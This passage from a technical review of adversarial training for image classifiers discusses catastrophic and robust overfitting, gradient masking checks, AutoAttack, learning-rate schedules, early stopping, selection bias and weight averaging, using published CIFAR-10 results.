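A random start only delays the collapse, from epoch 20 to epoch 70 according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, a random start raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. PGD-2 training also collapsed at larger budgets, so adding a second attack step does not guarantee that training will avoid collapse. A method that avoids collapse in a short run at 8/255 may still collapse in a longer run or at a larger budget.

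### The perturbation underfitting hypothesis

*Overfitting or Underfitting?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that the late loss of robustness in adversarial training is mainly "perturbation underfitting", in which the training attack weakens over time and the model stops encountering perturbations strong enough to learn from.

The evidence on FGSM is good. The perturbations that FGSM generated against the model it was training were also tested on a separate model trained with PGD-10. At epoch 21, they suddenly did no more damage to the separate model than random noise. In the same epoch, the FGSM-trained model's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.4% to 0%.

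For multi-step training, they estimate the shortfall $s(t)$ by subtracting the loss under the training attack from the loss under a stronger one. With PGD-5 training and PGD-20 as the stronger attack, this estimate kept growing. A simpler cause could be that the model becomes more confident, so missing the same perturbation makes a larger difference to cross-entropy. Their main measurements of the shortfall also stop at PGD-5, but the slow decline appears in their PGD-10 model too, whose accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 47.4% at epoch 30 to 31.7% at epoch 200.

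Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting when they trained and tested with PGD-10. This doesn't show that the training attack stayed strong enough, since it could have weakened on the training images only. If it had, a much stronger attack should fool the final model on many training images. But AutoAttack fooled the PGD-7 baseline of Stutz and colleagues on only 10.7% of training images, compared with 62.8% of test images. That model had become robust on its training images, so weak perturbations can't account for most of its failures on new ones.

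The hypothesis also implies that weaker training attacks lead to larger declines in robust accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' runs without a collapse, however, robust error rose no more with one-step FGSM than with PGD. It rose by 6.1 points with FGSM and 8.2 with PGD under $\ell_\infty$, and by 2.4 and 2.7 points under $\ell_2$.

Li and colleagues' strongest remaining evidence is that their own training method, APART, largely removes the decline. APART learns the attack's starting points and step sizes during training. But it also perturbs the inputs of layers inside the network, which may act as a regulariser, so its success may not come from stronger perturbations alone. Perturbation underfitting convincingly explains FGSM's collapse, but it probably contributes little, if anything, to robust overfitting under PGD-7 or PGD-10.

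### Gradient masking and how to look for it

Very large logits cause gradient masking by making the gradients vanish. In a collapsed FGSM model, the gradients do not vanish, but they point the attack in the wrong direction. No single test rules out masking, but several changes to the attack can expose it.

The simplest check is to add steps. If the average loss is still climbing at the last step, the attack has not converged. If the loss has levelled off, a stronger attack may still reach a higher one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes on four robust models. The loss levelled off each time, but at a lower value than their Auto-PGD (APGD) attack reached. APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. At set points, it halves the step size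 if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best perturbation so far. Varying the step size is therefore as important as adding steps.

Random restarts should make little difference on a healthy model. When Wong and colleagues increased the restarts from one to ten on two ImageNet models trained with FGSM, robust accuracy fell from 43.46% to 43.43% and from 30.28% to 30.18%. A drop of several percentage points would suggest that the attack often gets stuck.

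A different attack loss can succeed where cross-entropy gives no useful gradient. Croce and Hein use the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}, \dots$, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator compares the logit of the correct class with the largest logit among the other classes, so the loss is positive only when the model is wrong. The loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, because a constant that multiplies all of them cancels out.

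Attacks that need no gradients from the model are useful for the same reason. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, using only the model's output scores. A transfer attack generates adversarial examples against a separately trained model and tries them on the one under test. Both attacks normally do less damage than a direct gradient attack because they use less information about the model, so if either does more, the gradient attack is failing.

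The table illustrates these comparisons with Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Defences A and B are published methods whose gradients turned out to be unreliable.

| Model | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
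| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| Defence A | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Defence B | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The first two models show no warning signs. Changing the loss lowers their accuracy by at most a few points, and Square Attack is the weakest attack. Defence A looks extremely robust under cross-entropy, but changing the loss to DLR halves its accuracy. For Defence B, Square Attack is stronger than either gradient attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

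Checks with a stronger attack should cover both the training and held-out subsets at the best checkpoint, the last checkpoint and any point where a curve changes abruptly. If the stronger attack raises the loss by a similar amount everywhere, the original curve has about the right shape. If it raises the loss much more at the last checkpoint than at the best one, the original curve understates the rise in loss between them.

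### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't need to tune it for each model. The first two are APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on a targeted version of DLR, which is run for each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. Combining attacks can only raise the measured robust error, and it helps because different attacks succeed on different images. Defence B withstood Square Attack on 20.4% of images but withstood all four attacks on only 18.5%.

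Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the model's original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. Models trained with standard adversarial training usually lost only a few points.

One larger drop may have little to do with the attack. The table lists a CIFAR-100 model from Rice and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 28.1% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 19.0%. The 28.1% matches their best checkpoint, but their final checkpoint reached only 21.4% under their own PGD attack. The tested model's clean accuracy (53.8%) is also closer to the final checkpoint's (54.1%) than to the best checkpoint's (52.7%). Croce and Hein probably evaluated weights from late in training. If so, most of the nine-point difference is due to robust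 overfitting.

AutoAttack suits robust error because one successful perturbation proves that a model can be fooled. Measuring robust loss requires the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy, which AutoAttack isn't designed to find. It stops at the first misclassification, and two of its attacks optimize something other than cross-entropy. FAB, for example, tends to end just past the decision boundary, where the correct class is nearly tied with another. If those two classes share almost all the probability, the loss there is only slightly above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even if it is much higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

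For a stronger estimate of robust loss, one can run APGD on cross-entropy by itself, for its full number of steps on every image, and keep the highest loss it finds for each one. If several attacks are run, the highest loss any of them finds for each image gives the best estimate.

AutoAttack takes too much computation to use for a whole curve. Its gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run, so an image that resists every attack needs about 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further queries, compared with 20 steps for PGD-20. Like random restarts, AutoAttack is best used on only a few checkpoints.

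### When PGD and AutoAttack disagree about checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by validation PGD accuracy can select a collapsed model. Pan trained models with a fast method that collapsed in half its runs, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. In one collapsed run, that accuracy was 59.2%, higher than the roughly 55% that healthy models reached on test images. Under AutoAttack, the selected model's accuracy was 7.6%, compared with about 50% for the healthy models.

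Pan attributes this to the model having memorised the validation distribution, and says that no validation statistic could reveal it. The measurements don't establish that. The 59.2% comes from PGD-10 on validation images, while the low test figures, including 25.6% under PGD-50, come from stronger attacks. Gradient masking that makes PGD-10 fail but not PGD-50 would produce the same numbers. Running PGD-50 or AutoAttack on the validation images would distinguish the two explanations. If masking is the cause, this check would also have exposed the bad checkpoint.

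In a different collapsed run, the chosen checkpoint had a validation PGD-10 accuracy of 43.2% but an AutoAttack accuracy of 7.5%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was only 0.055, which would have been a warning. But the run with 59.2% had a normal-looking cosine of 0.854, so checking the cosine can't replace a stronger attack.

For healthy models, the attacks agree much better. On 500 images, Pan found that PGD-20 with five restarts and AutoAttack ranked the images by difficulty in almost the same order. Small differences between models are less reliable. Among three fast training methods, LIET came first under PGD-50, with 56.0% against 54.6% for both others, but last under AutoAttack, with 50.0% against 50.1% and 50.5%.

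## Learning rate, training length and the choice of checkpoint

In the usual CIFAR-10 run, robust test error falls when the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, then rises for most of the remaining epochs. The learning-rate schedule therefore largely determines when the most robust checkpoint appears and how much robustness the model loses by the end of training.

### The dip and the rise

Each weight update uses a small batch of images, so its direction is partly random. At a high learning rate, the weights jitter around a good solution instead of settling into it. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{h}{2}w^2$, and suppose every gradient carries random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After many updates with a small learning rate $\eta$, the jitter adds an average loss of about

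$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

so a tenfold drop in the learning rate removes about 90% of it. A deep network is far more complicated, but the quick dip fits this picture. In the ResNet-18 log described earlier, robust test loss fell from 1.41 to 1.27 in the first epoch after the drop, then reached 1.51 by the end of training.

A low learning rate also helps the network fit individual training images, which probably causes the rise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, collected attacked training images that their model misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. When the learning rate stayed constant, checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. When the rate had dropped, they classified most of the images correctly, but robust accuracy on test images fell.

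### Five schedules compared

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five learning rate schedules. The last column gives the number of epochs late in training with a learning rate of 0.01 or less, calculated from their descriptions.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Total epochs | Late epochs at 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 | 100 |
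| Gradual | starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 500 | 50 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, falls steadily to 0.01 over 50, then stays there | 200 | 50 |
| Cosine | falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 | about 40 |
| Cyclic | rises from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 80, then falls to 0 | 200 | about 6 |

Robust overfitting appeared with all five learning rate schedules. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but none of their best checkpoints had a robust error as low as the piecewise schedule's 46.7%. With a smooth schedule, the network has probably already started to memorise training images by the time the jitter has died down. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training, which makes sense because its learning rate is low only in the last few epochs. Extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

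*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports a similar result for a one-cycle schedule. The training curves became smoother, but with cross-entropy the robust test loss still fell and then rose.

Rice and colleagues also tuned the piecewise schedule. The standard drop in learning rate, to 0.01, gave a best robust error of 46.7%. Dropping the rate only to 0.05 gave 49.3%, and dropping it to 0.03 gave 47.8%, so a smaller drop in the rate produces a smaller dip in robust error. A drop to 0.006 gave 46.0%, slightly better than the standard schedule. Moving the drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave between 46.9% and 47.4%. These are best test errors from single runs, so differences of half a point mean little.

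A larger drop in the learning rate also leads to more overfitting. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no drop) to 20, and the later loss of robustness grew steadily with the factor.

### Overfitting without a drop

Wang and colleagues found no robust overfitting when they kept the learning rate constant, but it began promptly whenever they lowered the rate. They conclude that the drop causes robust overfitting by upsetting a balance between the attack and the training. Their experiment is good evidence that a drop can trigger robust overfitting, but other runs show that it can happen without a drop.

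A low learning rate seems to matter more for robust overfitting than the act of lowering it. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and robust error rose before any drop in the learning rate. With $\ell_2$ attacks, it was rising after the ninth epoch. They suggest that the starting rate was already below the threshold for overfitting. Their $\ell_\infty$ ImageNet model also deteriorated as they continued training it at a constant 0.001. Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at a constant 0.01 overfitted too, so the change of dataset cannot be the only explanation.

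Even a constant learning rate of 0.1 does not always prevent overfitting. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) used this rate throughout training, and their larger networks overfitted. They also trained for much longer and without the usual weight decay. With batch normalisation, multiplying a layer's weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by $c$, so one update turns the weight vector by only $1/c^2$ as much. Without weight decay the weights tend to grow, so a constant rate of 0.1 probably acts like a falling one.

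### Schedules that end before the rise

A short training schedule can hide robust overfitting by ending before it develops. The paper that introduced TRADES describes 100 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code trains for only 76, one epoch past the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first drop was the best. The released code therefore amounts to early stopping without using a validation set.

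A ResNet-18 trained on the 100-epoch TRADES schedule lost no robustness. The same network did overfit when the learning rate was dropped at epochs 100 and 150, so the lack of overfitting depended on the schedule.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) halves the learning rate in every epoch after the 75th and reports that this prevents overfitting. After ten halvings the rate is about a thousandth of its starting value, so the weights barely change and the robust loss curve has to flatten. The paper describes its schedule as an early-stopped version of the TRADES schedule.

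The length of a short schedule needs tuning. Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule and ended with a robust error of 53.2%, slightly below the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from their 200-epoch run. Shorter runs produced a worse final model, and longer runs overfitted. Choosing the number of epochs by held-out error is another way of choosing a checkpoint, but it requires a new training run for each length tried.

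A claim that a method prevents robust overfitting is more convincing if it holds when training continues long after the learning rate drops. Wang and colleagues tested their own method this way. It combines a smaller learning rate drop with a penalty on differences between the model's predictions and those of a copy that averages its past weights. They also used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500.

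### Training for a thousand epochs

Rice and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena, because their networks showed double descent as width increased but still overfitted at every width. If training a model longer made it more complex in the same way as widening it, longer training should eventually have helped too.

Dong and colleagues tested this by training for much longer. They trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and a constant learning rate, and found three patterns in robust test error:

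- In a large network, it fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs.
- In a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose.
- In a small network, it only fell.

They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time. They attribute it to label noise, which arises because an attack can change what an image shows while its label stays the same.

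The two sets of results are compatible. Rice and colleagues varied the width and trained for the usual number of epochs, which is too few to reveal a second fall after 1,000 epochs. Dong and colleagues varied both width and training time, but they also removed weight decay and kept the learning rate constant. They again saw a second fall with cyclic and cosine schedules stretched to 1,000 epochs, but not with a piecewise schedule, and they suggest that the very low learning rate late in training may have delayed it. Robust overfitting under the standard recipe could therefore be the start of a double descent, but nobody has shown the second fall under that recipe.

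Research on ordinary training offers other explanations for double descent over time. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that it arises when the test error is the sum of two U-shaped curves with minima at different times. Suppose one part of the error is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 at epochs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a part that the network learns more slowly is 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The total is 1.0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so it falls, rises and falls again. Under this explanation, double descent can occur even if the network doesn't have more parameters than training examples. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found that the second fall occurs only if noise in the training data exceeds a threshold, but that early stopping remains effective above a second, higher threshold.

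A second fall in test robust loss is useful for choosing a checkpoint only if the loss goes below its first minimum. Training for 1,000 epochs also takes five times as much computation as the usual 200. Stopping near the first minimum is safer unless a long run has already reached a lower loss.

### Early stopping with a validation set

Early stopping chooses the checkpoint by its robust error on images that the model has not trained on:

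1. Set aside a random part of the training set, such as 1,000 images, before training begins.
2. Fix the validation attack, the measure (usually robust error) and how often to apply it.
3. Train through the whole schedule, attack the validation images at each checkpoint, and save the weights whenever the validation error reaches a new low.
4. Evaluate the chosen checkpoint on the test set once, with a stronger attack.

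In the ResNet-18 run described earlier, Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 46.9% when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 validation images and 46.7% when they chose it using the test set, a difference of only about 20 of the 10,000 test images. A validation set of 1,000 images can't identify the best epoch exactly, but neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar enough that this matters little.

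Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) follow the same approach in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, with 1,024 validation images and PGD-40. They train two models for each setting and pick the better one using the same images.

Step 3 runs the whole schedule because stopping automatically is risky in adversarial training. A common rule ends training after a fixed number of epochs without improvement, known as the patience. Suppose the patience is 20 epochs, and validation error merely fluctuates around a constant level until the learning rate drops at epoch 100. The chance of a new best value at epoch $t$ is then $1/t$. To reach epoch 100, training needs at least one new best value in each block of 20 epochs, and the chance of that is at most

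$$\tfrac{20}{40}\times\tfrac{20}{60}\times\tfrac{20}{80}\times\tfrac{20}{100} \approx 0.8\%$$

In real runs the error still improves early on, so the chance is higher, but the rule could easily end training before the dip. If computation is limited, it is better to start counting only after the first drop.

The measure used to choose a checkpoint also matters. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen checkpoints with the best one in the same run, in ordinary training. For image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the checkpoint was chosen after a full run, by either validation accuracy or validation cross-entropy. In the worst 5% of cases, choosing by accuracy lost at least 1.8% of the best test accuracy, and choosing by cross-entropy lost at least 18.3%. This fits the tendency of held-out loss to rise while error is still falling. On tabular data, where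 training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, choosing by accuracy did slightly worse, with a corresponding loss of 19.8% against 17.1% for cross-entropy. These results suggest that a paper reporting robust error should choose its checkpoint by robust error after a full run, although nobody seems to have repeated the comparison under attack.

### Selection bias

The lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Suppose $m$ checkpoints all have the same true robust error $p$, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the lowest measurement is

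$$p - c_m\,\sigma, \qquad c_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad c_{50}\approx 2.25,\quad c_{200}\approx 2.75$$

With 1,000 images and a robust error near 50%, $\sigma$ is 1.6 points. The best of 50 checkpoints would appear about $2.25 \times 1.6 = 3.6$ points better than it is. With 10,000 images, this bias would be 1.1 points.

The real bias is smaller because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, all the checkpoints look better by a similar amount. This shared error does not affect which checkpoint is selected, and it averages to zero over many possible samples. Selection bias comes only from the noise that differs between checkpoints.

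We can estimate that part from how often the checkpoints disagree. Let $d$ be the share of images that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. If both have error $p$, the correlation $\rho$ between their noise satisfies

$$1-\rho = \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

and, if every pair of checkpoints has this correlation, the bias shrinks to $c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If $p$ is 50% and two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the images, $1-\rho$ is 0.2 and the bias falls from 3.6 to 1.6 points. If they disagree on 4%, it falls to 1.0.

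*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 ImageNet classifiers on unattacked images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. At their average accuracy of 75.6%, the formula gives $1-\rho \approx 0.41$, which reduces the bias by about a third. These classifiers had different architectures, so checkpoints from a single run should agree more, especially once the learning rate is low.

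Real checkpoints also differ in quality. Early and late ones may be so much worse than the best that noise can't cause them to be selected, which would leave fewer than 50 that could be.

This bias affects the error measured on whichever set is used to choose the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is chosen on the validation set, the validation error is too low, but the test error is still a fair estimate for that checkpoint. If it is chosen on the test set, the reported test error is too low. In the ResNet-18 run of Rice and colleagues, choosing on the test set instead of the validation set lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points.

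Repeated tuning on the same images can bias the results more. Mania and colleagues note that for $k$ models chosen without looking at the $n$ test images, the measured test errors stay within about $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ of their true values. If a researcher uses earlier scores to design later models, the bias can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. However, new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet revealed little or no overfitting of this kind.

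### Fluctuation that resembles overfitting

The difference between the best and final robust test error can be large even when the error has no upward trend. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier to CIFAR-10 and filled half of each training batch with them. The best robust test error was 40.2%, and the average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. This 6.9-point difference is nearly as large as in their main run, where they saw clear overfitting. But with the added images, the smoothed test curve was fairly flat, and individual epochs varied over a range of almost 10 points.

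A difference of 6.9 points is 1.6 standard deviations. If the error were normally distributed around a constant 47.1%, we would expect the lowest error in about a dozen independent epochs to be that far below the average. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from five epochs, but a flat curve could clearly produce this difference.

With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.5 points, so it can explain only a small part of the fluctuation. Even when the best of 200 checkpoints is selected, sampling error would lower the best value by at most 1.4 points on average. The weights at the best epoch really were more robust than those at most others, so choosing a checkpoint was worthwhile. But the difference doesn't show that further training did harm.

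Subtracting the lowest five-epoch average from the final five-epoch average, instead of subtracting the single best value, helps to separate a trend from fluctuation. This should make the difference much smaller in a run that only fluctuates but change it little in a run with a steady rise, unless the minimum is a very narrow dip.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging removes jitter without lowering the learning rate. After each update, the program adds a small share of the current weights $\theta$ to a running average $\theta'$:

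$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues with the weights $\theta$, and only the evaluation uses their moving average $\theta'$. The decay rate $\tau$ is typically 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) finds that averaging the weights and lowering the learning rate lead to different solutions.

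Wang and colleagues compared averaged and ordinary weights on CIFAR-10, choosing the best checkpoint with a validation set. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and all values are percentages.

| Network | Weights | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 47.5 | 42.3 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18 | averaged | 49.9 | 43.8 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
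| Wide ResNet | ordinary | 51.9 | 45.9 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Wide ResNet | averaged | 52.7 | 46.3 | 87.7 | 87.1 |

Averaging improved robust accuracy at both the best and the final checkpoint, but it did not shrink the drop between them. On the ResNet-18, the drop grew from 5.2 to 6.1 points, so averaging would look harmful if judged by the drop alone.

The averaged model overfits because the older weights make up a shrinking share of the average. With the batch size of 512 that Rebuffi and colleagues use, 1,000 updates take about ten epochs. Thirty epochs after the learning rate drops, weights from before the drop make up only 5% of the average. The schedule continues for about 130 epochs after the drop, and the averaged model's robust accuracy declines as well.

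The delay still makes it easier to choose a checkpoint. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaged weights kept their higher robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so missing the best checkpoint by a few epochs matters less. The length of the delay depends on batch size as well as $\tau$. With a batch size of 128, for example, 1,000 updates take only about two and a half epochs.

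These settings can determine whether a method appears to overfit. Dong and colleagues tested a published method that combines averaging with training on other models' predictions. Its best and last checkpoints differed by 0.1 points with the original averaging settings and by 1.0 points with the running average described above.

Weight averaging helps most when the ordinary weights do not overfit. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained with mixup or CutMix, the ordinary model's robust accuracy did not decline after the learning rate drop, and the averaged model's kept rising almost to the end of training. With mixup, the averaged model's robust accuracy dipped briefly just after the drop, which they attribute to averaging very different weights from before and after it. A short dip at that point in an averaged curve is therefore not a sign of overfitting.

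### When clean and robust accuracy peak at different epochs

Early stopping for robustness often lowers the final clean accuracy, which tends to keep rising after robust accuracy has peaked. The difference varies widely between networks. The table uses results from Dong and colleagues for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Each change is the value at the last checkpoint minus the value at the most robust one.

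| Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | +6.5 points | −3.1 points | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | +2.2 points | −5.9 points | 27% |
| WRN-28-5 | +1.1 points | −7.0 points | 13% |
| WRN-34-10 | +0.2 points | −6.3 points | 3% |

The last column shows one way to settle the conflict. If a share $a$ of the inputs is under attack, the overall accuracy is

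$$(1-a)\times\text{clean accuracy} + a\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

For the ResNet-18, the last checkpoint has higher overall accuracy than the checkpoint with peak robust accuracy only if less than 27% of inputs are under attack. For the VGG-19, that threshold is 68%, so stopping at the peak would be a poor choice for many uses. For the WRN-34-10, early stopping barely reduces clean accuracy.

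The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful and assumes that every attack is as strong as AutoAttack. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even share for the ResNet-18 falls from 27% to about 4%. Researchers should fix these weights before looking at the curves and apply them to the validation set. They should also report clean and robust accuracy from the same epoch, because no single checkpoint achieves the best clean accuracy from one epoch and the best robust accuracy from another.

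## Comparing training methods by their curves

Researchers usually present one of three numbers as evidence for a new training method: a lower robust error on held-out images at the end of training, a smaller robust generalisation gap, or a smaller best-to-last difference. These numbers often rank methods differently, and only the held-out error measures how well a model resists attacks on new images.

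### Four common variants

Plain adversarial training minimises cross-entropy on attacked images. Most comparisons include some of these variants:

- TRADES minimises cross-entropy on the clean image, plus a penalty when the model's predictions differ between the clean and the attacked image.
- MART uses a similar penalty but gives it more weight on images that the model classifies badly even without an attack.
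- Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the image. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly to raise the loss, so training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.
- Added data means extra training images, either unlabelled photographs that another classifier labels or images from a generative model.

### Why the methods' own losses cannot share an axis

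If $p(x)$ is the model's vector of class probabilities for image $x$, the TRADES loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \beta \sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree. Here is how two invented models compare on one image with two classes and $\beta = 5$:

| Model | Correct class, clean | Correct class, attacked | Robust cross-entropy | TRADES loss |
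|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Model A withstands the attack and model B does not, but B's TRADES loss is less than half of A's because the attack changes B's prediction so little. Plotting each method's own training loss would therefore compare different quantities.

AWP and added data cause related problems. AWP computes its loss at weights chosen to raise it, so the logged training loss is too high and the logged gap between training and test loss is too small. With added data, the logged training loss averages over original and added images. In one setting of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), only 30% of each batch comes from CIFAR-10 and the rest comes from a generative model.

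The usual way to compare methods is to attack every method's saved checkpoints in the same way and compute plain cross-entropy on the resulting adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues needed this to group models by how closely they fit the training set, since the same training-loss threshold would indicate different degrees of fit for plain training, TRADES and MART. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, note that the same problem makes it hard to stop training at a fixed loss.

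Test loss curves are also comparable only if they show the same loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) plots the TRADES loss on test images, so its values are not comparable with the robust cross-entropy in other papers. Even when all the curves show cross-entropy, the comparison favours methods that make a model less confident, such as label smoothing, so it needs robust error too.

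### Three summaries of the same runs

The final test error can be split in two ways. If $t^*$ is the best checkpoint and $T$ the last,

$$\hat E_{\text{test}}(T) = \hat E_{\text{train}}(T) + G(T) = \hat E_{\text{test}}(t^*) + D$$

A model with a high test error can still have a small gap $G$ if its training error is also high, and a small best-to-last difference $D$ if its best checkpoint was also poor. For a model that guesses at random, $G$ and $D$ are both about zero.

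Stutz and colleagues compared 19 training variants on CIFAR-10, nearly all of them modifications of the same ResNet-18 baseline. The table shows robust error under AutoAttack for eleven of them as a percentage, and the gap and best-to-last difference in percentage points.

| Variant | Final test | Final training | Gap | Early-stopped test | Best-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images added | 48.9 | 43.2 | 5.7 | 48.9 | 0.0 |
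| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 6.1 | 53.5 | 0.5 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 0.7 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 3.3 |
| Self-supervision | 57.1 | 45.0 | 12.1 | 56.8 | 0.3 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 12.5 | 56.9 | 1.7 |
| MiSH activation | 59.8 | 5.3 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 6.1 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 7.0 |
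| MART | 61.0 | 20.8 | 40.2 | 54.7 | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 62.8 | 10.7 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 8.2 |

(AutoAugment applies a learned set of image alterations, self-supervision adds a second task that needs no labels, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss.)

TRADES and self-supervision finish with nearly the same test error, 56.7% and 57.1%. The gap for TRADES is more than three times as large, but only because TRADES fits the training images much better, with a training error of 15.8% compared with 45.0% for self-supervision. With early stopping, TRADES reaches a test error of 53.4% and self-supervision 56.8%. Self-supervision has the smaller gap and the smaller best-to-last difference, but TRADES gives a more robust model if checkpoints can be saved.

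Weight clipping shows no robust overfitting, but its error is 1.9 points higher than the early-stopped baseline's. MiSH has a larger train-test gap than the baseline at the end of training, but its test error is 3.0 points lower.

Stutz and colleagues sorted the variants by final error into good, middle and poor groups. The good group's mean error was 54.3% and the poor group's was 61.0%. With early stopping, the good group's mean fell to 53.6% and the poor group's to 54.4%, while the middle group had the highest error, 56.0%. The good group's remaining 0.8-point advantage over the poor group comes from the one variant trained with extra images, without which its early-stopped mean is also about 54.4%. These results suggest that the good variants without extra data helped mainly by protecting the final model from overfitting, and that early stopping protected the poor variants just as well.

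These are mostly single runs on 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two between methods are uncertain. Stutz and colleagues also report each method with its best hyperparameters. If they chose these by final robustness, they would have favoured strong regularisation, which might have worsened some of the early-stopped results.

### Plain training against TRADES

The choice of checkpoint once made TRADES look much better than plain adversarial training. The original TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, which researchers generally took as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on an early checkpoint. When they also chose the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, the robust error was 42.3%.

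Their own PGD attack was slightly stronger and raised the two errors to 43.2% and 45.0%. With that attack, the apparent winner depends on which checkpoints we compare:

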